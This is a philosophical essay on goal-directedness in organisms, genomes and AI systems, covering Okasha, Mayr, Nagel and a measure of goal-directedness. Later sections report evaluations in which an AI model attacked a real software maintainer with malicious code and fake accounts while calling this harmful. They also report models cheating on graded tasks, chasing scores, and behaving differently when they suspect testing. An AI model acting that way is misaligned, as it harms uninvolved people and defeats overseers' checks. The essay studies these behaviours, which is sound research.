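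Okasha leaves open whether goal-directed processes share some internal feature, most promisingly an inner representation of the goal, or whether we should stop treating them as a natural kind.

### Organisms as agents that maximize fitness

Projection could be an error that scientists ought to eliminate, or a useful fiction that they ought to keep. Evolutionary biology is a good test case, because biologists often describe organisms as agents pursuing a goal. Derek Roff called reproduction the primary goal of any organism. Others say that organisms maximize their fitness, which is roughly their success in leaving descendants. Okasha gives two typical explanations: female rats kill malformed offspring because they know the young won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them, and worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead.

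This is false as an account of what goes on in the bee. Its nervous system is too simple for such a wish, and Okasha attributes the egg-eating to its hormones. But the same sentence may correctly state why natural selection favoured egg-eating. The error is mistaking an evolutionary explanation for a description of what makes the bee act. In such explanations, "goal" means the evolutionary function of the behaviour.

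Biologists already attribute functions to single traits. Okasha argues that the concept of an agent adds something because it applies to the whole organism. Treating an organism as an agent assumes that it has what he calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they serve one overall end. This assumption is usually correct, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their genes, but it can be wrong.

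Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry a variant of the X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm bearing a Y chromosome, so they produce far fewer viable sperm than other males. The trait spread because it benefits the X chromosome, although it harms the fly. An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to swallow it. This helps the parasite, which needs to get into a sheep, but does nothing for the ant. A biologist who asked what the fly or the ant was trying to achieve would find no answer.

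Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. The gene could spread, and a biologist could explain why, but not by referring to what the mouse wants, since the killing works against the survival of her offspring.

Describing an organism as an agent works where the genes in it have the same evolutionary interests and fails where they do not. If the pattern were purely imaginary, the description would fit the infected ant as well as a healthy one. It therefore picks out a real pattern in Dennett's sense, even though no bee wants anything. Projection and realism are less opposed than they first seem, because a description can be untrue of an animal's mind and still accurately describe how its traits fit together.

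### Turning the stance into a number

Dennett gave no way to calculate how much attributing a goal helps to predict behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) supplied one in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, chiefly with AI systems in mind. Under their measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that assuming it is optimizing for that outcome lets us predict its behaviour better than chance.

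Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to the left or to the right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell where it is before moving one way or the other. To calculate a score, an observer goes through four steps:

1. Choose a decision (which way the mouse moves) and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Here the cheese is worth +1 and no cheese is worth −1.
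2. For every level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill, and it allows for incompetent agents as well as perfect ones.
3. Among these model behaviours, pick the one that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a purely random guess.

For one decision with *n* options, the formula is

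MEG = max over *q* of the average of [ln *q*(action | situation) − ln(1/*n*)].

*q* runs over the model behaviours from step 2, and the average is over what the mouse does. The result is in *nats* because the formula uses the natural logarithm, ln. If there are several decisions, the formula adds up the bracketed terms.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. In each model behaviour, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × utility), where β expresses how strongly the agent favours better outcomes. The best-fitting value is β = ln 2. Going to the cheese then has weight 2 and going the other way has weight ½, so the model mouse reaches the cheese with probability 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. The rest is arithmetic:

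- average log-probability under this model: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50
- log-probability of a random guess: ln ½ ≈ −0.69
- goal-directedness: −0.50 − (−0.69) ≈ 0.19 nats

The score is ln 2 minus the entropy, or unpredictability, of a choice with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69, while one that moves at random scores 0. Dennett's lectern also scores 0, because attributing a desire to it doesn't improve the prediction.

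Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting β halves. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, and they note that a minus sign could mark avoidance. An observer who doesn't know what the system's goal might be can calculate the score for a class of utility functions and take the highest.

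They tested the measure on a simulated agent in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, which had to reach a corner without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes pushed it off course. The more often the agent moved at random, the lower its score. In another experiment, they tested optimal agents while enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for reaching the enlarged goal fell, because success had become easier and was therefore weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The highest score across all the candidate goals stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares in particular.

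### No cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure is objective. In their simplest counterexample, there is no cheese to find, so every strategy is equally good and wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese optimally. They conclude that the definition, unless it is qualified, makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

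MacDermott and colleagues can answer this with their proof that a system scores zero for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the proof but reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true in the sense that none of them is goal-directed towards it, which seems harmless. The example does reveal a different weakness, which is that a mouse that searches an empty grid all day scores the same as one that sleeps, although most people would say that only the first is looking for cheese. An observer would have to put cheese back in the grid to get evidence of that goal. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this when they write that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

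In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the theorem may not cover this case, because the mouse's choice still affects the route. But the formula covers this case without the theorem. If both routes have the same utility, the most random behaviour that achieves that utility is a coin toss, and the score is zero. The mouse can score above zero only if the observer gives the two routes different values, and then the candidate goal is to take a particular route into the black hole.

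Their objection about the fineness of goals is much harder to answer. A mouse might want any cheese, a particular kind, this piece, or just relief from hunger. A tennis player might be trying to win, or to win by a certain margin. Adding a condition to a goal produces a different goal, and the behaviour so far may fit both. Suppose there is cheese on both sides and the mouse always goes left. Its behaviour scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, since either direction would have worked, but 0.69 for the goal of getting the left-hand piece. The grid experiment with the enlarged goal produced the same effect.

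MacDermott and colleagues concede more generally that the score depends heavily on which variables the observer includes and how finely they divide the outcomes. In the extreme case, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. The authors also prove that if the mouse's choice affects its hunger only through the cheese, its score for getting the cheese is at least as high as its score for relieving hunger. The measure therefore cannot distinguish an end from the only means of reaching it. Further tests, such as offering the mouse another food, can help, but someone has to think of the alternatives first. The plankton that steer by light raise the same problem.

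The scores also depend on ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell that finds the cheese 60 per cent of the time scores only 0.02, however much it may want cheese, so other researchers have devised tests that correct for ability.

The last objection adds a second mouse. Both mice choose where to go at the same time, and each smells the cheese and observes the other's decision. Each decision depends on the other, so the diagram of causes contains a loop, which the mathematics behind the measure does not allow. If the mice compete, one may also walk away from the cheese as a bluff, and the other must guess whether the first is bluffing or is bad at picking up the scent. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that game theory can handle such cases only under restrictive assumptions, and that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

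The loop disappears if each mouse reacts to the other's *previous* move. An observer can also hold one mouse's habits fixed and treat them as part of the other's environment, although the resulting score holds only when the partner has those habits. The amount of calculation is still a problem. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their method may be unworkable for large problems, and they tested it only on small grids.

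Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this that a score measures only how well a system fits the observer's model, and that several equally valid interpretations can coexist. They would rather watch how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, a paper on why AI agents might resist human control, replies that the measure makes the interpretation explicit because its candidate goals are stated. Clark concedes that a high score shows only that the behaviour fits some utility function, not that this function is the agent's own.

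That verdict seems right, and it is less damaging than the title of Rajcic and Søgaard's paper suggests. The speed of a train also depends on what we measure it against, and nobody infers that speed is in the eye of the beholder. Two observers who agree on the outcomes and the setting will both get 0.19 for the mouse. But they must choose the outcomes before they can calculate the number, so it cannot settle which goal a process has.

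### What does a chatbot want?

Language models, the networks trained on text that run chatbots, are natural candidates for the intentional stance. Few users know anything about a chatbot's program, but they can predict that it will try to answer their question and will change its answer if they point out a mistake. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) observes that if people produced such replies, we would assume that they wanted to be cooperative. He thinks that treating the models this way gives us considerable predictive power, but that it seems implausible that they want to communicate anything. He therefore credits them with a much narrower aim, making good moves in what he calls the chat game.

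Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, offer a different reason to attribute desires and intentions. On one account, a model is like a library, and its sentences have meaning only because they derive from sentences that people wrote. This account makes it hard to explain how a model can coin a new name, such as one for a program it has just written, and keep using it to refer to that program, since no earlier text gave the name that meaning. The problem is easy to solve if the model itself can intend to refer to something. Interpretationists, who hold as Dennett did that patterns in behaviour are enough for beliefs and desires, can say that the model has such intentions. Lederman and Mahowald stress that this would not make the model conscious or even intelligent, since interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have desires.

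By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain kinds of intention, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. An interpretationist will reject the second premise. Someone who is sure that a chatbot's directions to the station mean something can also conclude that either the model has these intentions or meaning does not require them.

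Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have a mind?*, divide the question into whether language models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They argue that models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representation, but they find the evidence about action inconclusive. Dispositions to act matter more for deciding whether models have desires, and conversation alone is poor evidence of them. MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful, because any consistent system seems perfectly aimed at its own actions. Models that work as agents, with tools that change files and accounts, provide better evidence, because an observer can compare what they say with what they do.

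### An attack that the model called harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project unconnected with the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

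During the attack, the model had described its targets as simulated characters. An innocent interpretation is that it wanted to complete the exercise and was wrong about who was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this interpretation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's technical report of October, by replaying the scene without an internet connection. They inserted into the summary of earlier work that the model relied on up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

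After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 trials, counting preparation for a further attack as continuing. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 trials.

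Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked in conditions where they said that attacking would cause harm. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct.

Someone who takes the intentional stance has to make sense of both the answers and the attacks, since answering a question is behaviour too. They could interpret the model as knowing about the harm but giving it little weight compared with completing the task. This fits the trials well, because information about the victim made no difference, while an explicit prohibition usually did. The reasoning is similar to that of the devaluation experiments, which change one factor at a time to find out what an action depends on.

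Another interpretation is that the model's beliefs shift with what it is doing. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often argued, on bad grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers catalogued favoured the conclusion that would permit the attack. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its tasks, but they describe their evidence for that cause as indirect.

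A third possibility is that no single set of beliefs and desires fits, because the model lacks the unity that Okasha requires of an agent. The training that shapes its answers to direct questions may have had less effect on its conduct in long tasks. In that case, there is no general answer to what the model wants, though there may be an answer to what it pursues during a long exercise. The narrower answer is more useful for predicting the next attack, and what the model says in a separate conversation is a poor guide to it.

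The same behaviour can be consistent with more than one goal. Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, did not attack in any of the replayed trials. It also reasoned more often that someone might be testing its alignment, that is, whether it acts as its makers intend. An aversion to harming people would explain its restraint, and so would a tendency to behave well when it suspects such a test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed, because the behaviour they predict would differ only when the model does not suspect a test.

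## Goals encoded in an evolved program

An observer may be unable to tell from something's behaviour alone which of two goals it has. Knowing what controls the behaviour might settle the question, and Ernst Mayr believed that biologists had found such a controller in the genetic program.

In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) defended sentences such as "the turtle swims to the shore in order to lay her eggs". Many philosophers of the time hoped to replace them with plainer ones, such as "the turtle swims to the shore and lays her eggs", but Mayr argued that "in order to" adds something true. He called the turtle's swim *teleonomic*, meaning that its goal-directedness is due to the operation of a program.

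A program guides a teleonomic process towards an endpoint that the program specifies. The endpoint may be a bodily structure, a physiological state, a place that a migrating animal reaches, or an act that completes a sequence of behaviour. Mayr defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it to a goal. The program contains a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using the blueprint.

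Because the program is a material thing, already in the turtle's body when she sets off, ordinary causes can explain her swim.

### Endpoints that are not goals

A red-hot iron bar cools until it reaches room temperature, and a dropped stone falls until it hits the ground. Mayr called such processes *teleomatic* because natural laws bring them to an end automatically. They have endpoints but no goals, so it makes no sense to ask what they are for.

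Hearts and other adapted features belong in a separate category. They result from natural selection, but Mayr thought it misleading to call them teleological because they are structures rather than processes. They carry out teleonomic processes, as the heart does when it circulates the blood. Nahas reports a similar example from Mayr's 1974 paper, a torpedo in storage, which has a function but is not pursuing a goal.

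Evolution produces the programs but is not itself teleonomic, because natural selection favours whatever has worked so far and has no targets for later generations. Nahas explains that Mayr therefore insisted on separating how a program works now, which is where teleonomy applies, from how it came to exist.

### Closed programs, open programs and purposes

In a *closed* program, the DNA contains the complete instructions. Mayr thought that most instinctive behaviour in insects works this way. An *open* program leaves room for information that the animal acquires during its life. A gosling inherits a tendency to follow a parent, but learns from early experience what to follow. Some insects also use experience, such as solitary wasps that learn the location of their nest.

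Programs can exist outside the DNA. When a turkey cock displays to a hen, a program in his nervous system controls his movements. His genes helped to build that program, but it now operates independently of them. Mayr called such programs *somatic* and suggested that each stage of an embryo acts as a somatic program for the next.

Some animals also deliberately pursue goals they have in mind. According to Okasha, Mayr called this purposive behaviour and considered it common in mammals and birds as well as humans. He distinguished it from teleonomic behaviour but regarded both as goal-directed. The program view therefore does not have to explain a trip to the chemist's shop in the same way as a tadpole's growth.

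### Why feedback comes second

Mayr agreed that organisms constantly use negative feedback, but unlike Wiener, he did not regard it as the core of purpose. Disturbances keep pushing an embryo off course, for example, and corrective mechanisms make the normal outcome almost certain. Mayr held that goal-seeking is characterized by a mechanism that initiates it, and that corrective mechanisms only help an organism reach its goal more precisely.

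Nahas reports that in the 1974 paper Mayr called feedback devices "executive mechanisms" that operate while an organism translates its program. A homing torpedo corrects its own course toward a target that a naval officer chose, and a thermostat holds a temperature that somebody set.

Shortening days may start a bird's migration without determining where the bird goes. The torpedo and the thermostat illustrate a slightly different point, that without a target, feedback has no difference to reduce.

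That claim is correct, but it does not show that the target is written in a code. The blood's water content of 90 per cent could be the level at which the responses of the kidneys and muscles balance, with no instruction that contains the number. Mayr could answer that genes determine how strongly each organ responds, but the figure would then be a result of the program and not part of it.

### Nagel's objections

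Nagel's main objection was that nobody looks at a program before calling a process goal-directed. People knew that salmon return to their home streams long before anyone knew about DNA. Nagel considered such judgements reliable, so he looked for a definition based on observable behaviour. Suppes agreed with him in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*.

Okasha replies that Nagel confused how we can tell that a process is goal-directed with what makes it so. The reply is convincing, because the two can differ. For thousands of years people recognized gold by its colour and weight, but it is gold because of the number of protons in its atoms.

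Chemists can count those protons without relying on the colour, but Mayr admitted that biologists infer that a program exists from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If the turtle's trip to the beach is the only evidence for her program, citing the program adds little to the description of the trip. The program view needs separate evidence from molecular biology that organisms contain programs.

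Nagel also argued that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed but not goal-directed. Mayr was willing to call some reflexes teleonomic, such as the blink that protects the eye, but he dismissed the knee-jerk as an irrelevant property of certain nerves, comparable to the sound of the heart. This answer creates a problem for his definition. Genes presumably shape the wiring of both reflexes, so the difference must be that natural selection favoured the blink for its result. But Mayr also wrote that the origin of a program is irrelevant to its definition.

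He could give a better answer from physiology. The doctor's hammer stretches the thigh muscle, which contracts in response and makes the free-hanging leg kick. When a person is standing, the same reflex helps keep the knee from buckling. It then acts as a negative feedback loop that resists changes in the muscle's length, which makes it a fair candidate for goal-directedness even by Nagel's standard.

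*Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* recounts another objection, which concerned the distinction between open and closed programs. Nagel found the intuitive idea clear but thought it hard, if not impossible, to apply in practice. Every animal needs warmth and food to develop, and nobody would call these instructions. But there is no obvious rule for separating outside influences that are conditions for running the program from those that add information to it.

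The unclear boundary between the two kinds of program is a minor problem by itself, since both kinds make a process goal-directed. The gosling is a harder case, because its inherited program does not contain the goal of staying close to this particular goose. The gosling learned from experience which goose to follow. Mayr could reply that by the time the gosling follows her, the completed program is in its nervous system. That is plausible, but it implies that the program containing the goal is not the one that evolved.

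Finally, Nagel doubted that Mayr could exclude automatic processes without also excluding things he wanted to keep. A mechanical clock runs because a spring unwinds and pushes a set of gears, which is as automatic as the cooling of iron. Mayr at first applied the word "teleonomic" to artefacts that people fix to get a result they want, such as loaded dice, but by 1992 he had withdrawn this and regarded human artefacts as "only analogs". That excludes the clock, but it also seems to exclude computers, even though Mayr took the idea of a program from them and wrote that the two kinds of program are strictly equivalent.

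If a process is programmed whenever we can predict its outcome, then a lump of uranium is programmed to decay. The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels argued similarly that a stone is programmed to fall. Mayr answered that predictability is not the test, and that on Engels's view a stone that killed someone in the mountains would have been programmed to kill. The second reply is unfair to Engels, because her view commits her only to saying that the stone was programmed to fall.

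His comparison with uranium is stronger. Every lump of uranium decays according to the same law, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique. A frog's egg and a newt's egg obey the same laws and contain mostly the same substances, yet they develop into different animals, partly because their DNA sequences differ.

The program view and the system-property view are consistent, as Suppes pointed out, so Nagel did not have to deny that organisms contain programs. He preferred the system-property view as a definition because people recognize goals without inspecting programs, but Okasha's reply removes that reason. The two views still disagree about some cases. The knee-jerk has instructions but no way around an obstacle, so it is goal-directed on the program view but not on Nagel's, and Nagel's verdict is the more natural one. A system that corrected its course without any coded instructions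 would be goal-directed only on Nagel's view.

### What would make a genome a program?

Cells translate DNA into proteins using the genetic code, in which groups of three DNA letters stand for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Keller (2015), in *Cognitive functions of metaphor in the natural sciences*, compares this to Morse code and accepts the comparison without reservation. But a program for a frog would have to determine how the proteins come together as a frog, not just list them.

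Keller argues that biologists conflated the code for proteins with a code for the whole organism. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote of a "code-script" in the chromosomes, from which an all-knowing mind could tell whether an egg would become a hen, a beetle or a woman. He added that the chromosomes also helped to carry out the plan. Molecular biologists later deciphered the code for proteins, and people began to speak as if they had deciphered the code-script too. According to Keller, biologists still had no adequate account of how proteins become organized into an organism.

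Keller makes a more direct criticism in an earlier paper, *Elusive locus of control in biological development* (1999). She argues that if there are instructions for development at all, they are spread throughout the fertilized egg, and at least some are not in the DNA. Biologists had treated the DNA as the program and the rest of the cell as the data it works on. Keller considers this a category mistake, because the line between program and data need not match the line between genes and the rest of the cell.

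Mayr wanted to locate the goal in a single place. Nahas notes that he approvingly quoted the biophysicist Max Delbrück's description of DNA as an "unmoved mover", which creates form without itself changing. But the cell also switches genes on and off. DNA therefore both controls the cell and is controlled by it, so it is hard to regard DNA as the sole source of control.

Signals from outside the organism also affect gene activity. Gilbert (2005), in *Mechanisms For The Environmental Regulation Of Gene Expression*, describes three routes. The nervous system can respond to the surroundings by releasing hormones that change gene activity, outside factors can alter the chemical marks on DNA, and microbes living in an animal can switch on its genes directly. Gilbert (2012), in *Ecological Developmental Biology*, regards such signals as essential to normal development. In many reptiles, for example,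 temperature determines whether an egg produces a male or a female.

The fungus *Candida albicans*, which often infects people, is a well-studied case. Newman (2002), in *Developmental mechanisms*, reports that it grows mainly as single oval cells in a rich medium. When it starves, it grows as chains of cells with long filaments. The gene TUP1 normally helps keep the genes for the chains switched off. After researchers deleted both copies of TUP1, the fungus grew only as chains.

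One biologist suggested that the fungus has no default form. Its final form depends on the food as well as the genome.

Mayr could describe this as a program with two branches, one for plenty and one for starvation. Newman finds it highly implausible that the two forms evolved as separate genetic programs. He proposes that the earliest animals owed their shapes to the physics of cell clusters. For example, cells that stick to one another with different strengths can sort themselves into layers. In his account, genes that made animals develop one of the possible shapes reliably spread only later. In an imaginary example, an animal forms zero, seven or 25 segments depending on the temperature, until a mutation fixes the number at seven.

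Newman's account of the origin of animal form is speculative, and he grants that program-like routines of gene expression control development in modern animals. The physics still counts against Mayr, because cells that sort themselves by stickiness are no more programmed than oil that separates from water. An embryo therefore reaches its endpoint partly through teleomatic processes. Mayr accepted that programs work through physical and chemical laws, but if those laws supply much of the embryo's shape, the genome does not need to contain a blueprint of it.

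### Rules in no particular order

Some biologists reject this criticism entirely. In *Our genes*, a review of one of Keller's books, Wolpert insists that genes provide the embryo with a developmental program. His reasons are that evolutionary changes in development come only from changes in genes, and that DNA is the only molecule in the cell that replicates. Even if both claims are true, they show that genes are central to heredity, not that genes contain instructions for a whole animal. Changing a gene could change development without the gene containing such instructions, just as changing an ingredient changes a cake although the ingredient doesn't contain the recipe.

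A more promising defence relies on a broader notion of a program. Keller observes that many critics had in mind something like a concert program, a fixed list of items in order. Computer programs, by contrast, contain conditional instructions of the form "if this, then that". She suggests that the notion of a program might be revived if biologists kept this in mind. Calcott also thinks that many objections depend on too narrow an idea of programs.

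In *The genome and the stored program concept*, Planer (2013) worked out a partial version of the idea of a genetic program. He counted genes for transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off, as instructions, and genes for purely structural proteins as data. A year later he argued that genetic programs do not exist, because a cell carries out its instructions all at once, while a computer retrieves them in sequence.

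Capraru (2024) argues in *Making sense of 'genetic programs'* that a program does not need a fixed sequence of steps. The logician Emil Post devised *production systems*, unordered sets of if-then rules that share a memory. A rule can take effect whenever the memory matches its condition. In the cell, the mixture of molecules around the DNA serves as the memory.

Capraru's example is the *lac* operon, a group of three genes that the gut bacterium *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar lactose. The bacterium prefers glucose, so making the proteins for lactose is worthwhile only when glucose is low and lactose is available. In simplified form, the rules are:

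- If glucose is low, an activator attaches next to the genes.
- If the cell contains no lactose, a repressor stays attached to the DNA and blocks the genes.
- If the activator is attached and the repressor is not, the cell can read the genes and make the proteins.

One of the proteins lets more lactose in, and another splits it into simpler sugars. The order in which the rules are listed doesn't matter. The control is also graded. A repressor bound to the main site reduces the operon's activity by 95 per cent, while one bound to a second site as well reduces it by more than 99.9 per cent. A molecule derived from lactose weakens the repressor's binding in stages.

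The part that responds to lactose, the repressor, is a protein. Capraru concludes that proteins encode instructions too, and proposes the name "biomolecular programs". This comes close to Keller's claim that the instructions are spread through the cell. Capraru and Keller still disagree about how useful the word "program" is, but they disagree much less about where a program would be located.

Nagel's uranium objection applies again under the looser definition. One of Capraru's rules is, roughly, that if the repressor meets the molecule derived from lactose, the two bind. "If iron meets water and oxygen, it rusts" has the same form, and nobody thinks that iron contains a program. A defender of the definition needs a further restriction, and a reasonable one is that the link between condition and result could have been different. This excludes iron, which cannot respond to water and oxygen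 in any other way, but not the *lac* repressor, which genetic engineers routinely use to control other genes. With that restriction, the case for a modest sort of program in the cell is good.

### What is left of Mayr's theory

Even this modest program lacks the blueprint of a goal that Mayr's definition requires. The rules for the *lac* operon specify only what happens next under present conditions, and none of them describes a well-fed bacterium or any other end. Laboratory workers often add IPTG, a synthetic compound that disables the repressor but that the bacterium cannot digest. If glucose is low, the cell then makes proteins for digesting lactose even when there is no lactose, although every rule has operated normally.

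Mayr's answer to backward causation still holds if "program" is only a metaphor, or a name for rules of this kind. The contents of a frog's egg exist before the frog and cause it to develop, whether or not they are a code. His contrast with cooling iron also holds in a weaker form, because the egg's development depends on an arrangement that evolved and could have been different under the same laws of nature.

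Nahas treats a program as an artefact that somebody writes for a purpose, so that calling the genome a program tacitly borrows the purpose of a programmer. Pittendrigh later called the genome a program and named "Darwin's Demon" as its programmer. The objection is fair against the idea of a blueprint, which suggests that someone planned the result. It is weaker against the rules of the *lac* operon, because a repressor can block a gene without anyone having intended it to.

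But those rules do not determine which goal the process has. A biologist can say that they are for feeding on lactose because natural selection favoured bacteria that had them, but this appeals to the history that Mayr wanted to keep out of the definition, and it gives the rules a function rather than a goal. Someone who instead identifies the goal by what the cell keeps achieving despite disturbances has adopted Nagel's view, and the rules then explain how the cell keeps achieving it. Mayr's original idea, that the goal is already present inside the organism, fits better when the organism has an inner representation of the goal. A salmon's brain may represent its home stream, but the *lac* operon contains no comparable representation.

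## Where the goal of a machine is encoded

Software can store a representation of an end state, which the *lac* operon lacks. Although Mayr came to regard machines as mere analogues of organisms, he took the idea of a program from computers, so his view might suit machines better than genomes. Whether it does depends on what a given program contains.

### Scripts, controllers and chess programs

A robot arm in a car factory sprays paint by moving through a list of positions. The list is a code that exists before the arm moves, and its last entry fixes where the arm stops, so the movement satisfies much of Mayr's definition. But if no car arrives, the arm sprays anyway, because nothing in the list refers to a car. Like the knee-jerk reflex, the arm has instructions but cannot deal with an obstacle.

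A defender of Mayr could still argue that the arm's movement is goal-directed, because some animal behaviour is equally rigid. A greylag goose that has started to roll an egg back into her nest often finishes the movement after someone has taken the egg away, and few biologists would deny that egg-rolling has a goal. But a script can serve a goal that it does not contain. Biologists identify the goal of egg-rolling from what the movement normally achieves, just as a visitor to the factory learns from the engineers that the arm is there to paint cars.

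A car's cruise control stores its goal as a target speed, say 100 kilometres per hour. Several times a second, it subtracts the actual speed from the target. When the car slows to 95 on a hill, the difference is 5 and the controller sends the engine more fuel. If the driver changes the stored number to 80, the same instructions slow the car to 80. A goal is *explicit* in a program when an item in the program represents the end state, the other instructions use that item to select actions, and changing the item changes the end state that the system approaches.

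The goal of a traditional chess program is also explicit. The program has a test for checkmate and a procedure that searches for it, but no stored picture of the final position, since checkmate can take countless forms. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on for several turns. It gives each resulting position a value, with a win highest and a loss lowest. It then plays the move that leads to the highest value if the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program. If a programmer swaps the values of winning and losing, the same search picks moves that lead toward a loss.

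Other goals are only *implicit*: the instructions steer the system towards an end that nothing in the code represents. Dennett reported a chess programmer's complaint that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know before playing against the program, but no line of code represented that aim, and the tendency arose from other instructions. A robot that always keeps its right hand on the wall will find its way from the entrance of a maze to the exit if all the walls are connected, although its code has instructions about walls and turns but none about the exit.

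Mayr's phrase "a blueprint of the goal" describes the cruise control almost literally, but it does not fit the maze robot, whose code is equally consistent with the aim of finding the exit and the aim of touching as much wall as possible. The program view thus works for some software, but it works because that software represents its goal. Running a program is not enough, since the robot arm and the maze robot do that too.

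### What the trainers write and what the network learns

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They choose a *training objective*, a formula that scores the outputs of a neural network. A training procedure then adjusts the network's *weights*, which are millions or billions of numbers, in small steps that improve the score. The weights control what the finished network does, but the formula is usually not part of it. Mayr similarly described natural selection as a process that shapes programs without being part of them.

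A trained system can therefore have a goal in three senses: what the training objective rewards, what the system is instructed to do in the prompt, and what the network actually pursues. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for replies that people like, and a user asks it for honest criticism of a poem. If the chatbot praises a bad poem, it has not followed the instruction. It may be pursuing the user's approval, or just producing the kind of reply that won approval during training.

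A machine's learned goal can differ from its training objective even if the objective is exactly what the developers intended. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) using CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past pits and monsters to reach a coin, the only source of reward. They trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right end, until it was good at the game. Then they put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

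During training, an agent seeking the coin would have earned the same rewards as one seeking the end of the level, so the rewards could not favour either goal. Similarly, light and safety from predators occur together for plankton. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often. The experiment shows that the agent was not pursuing the coin, but not whether it was trying to reach the end or only to keep moving right.

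Later work has found a different kind of mismatch in language models, which developers now train on huge numbers of automatically graded tasks. The security company Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026), explains that such a model can learn to pass a check without doing the task. *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs* (Redwood Research, November 2026) found that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cheat because it increases their score. The CoinRun agent pursued something that had merely accompanied the reward, whereas these models seem to pursue the score itself, at the expense of what it was meant to measure.

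What a model pursues can also depend on its surroundings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find. The model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on many other graded tasks. But it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. If the model had a single learned goal of getting high scores, that goal was inactive much of the time. It may be more accurate to say the model had one pattern of behaviour for graded tasks and another for everything else.

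The newest models cheat less. TechRadar reports that in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time, while several models from other companies cheated more than 10 per cent of the time. These figures measure only conduct, and a model could have a low rate because it aims to do the task properly or because it recognizes situations in which cheating gets caught.

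### Classifiers that look for goals

Since different goals can produce the same behaviour, some researchers have looked for goals inside the network. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can train a *probe*, a second and usually much smaller network, to predict some property from these numbers. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that property.

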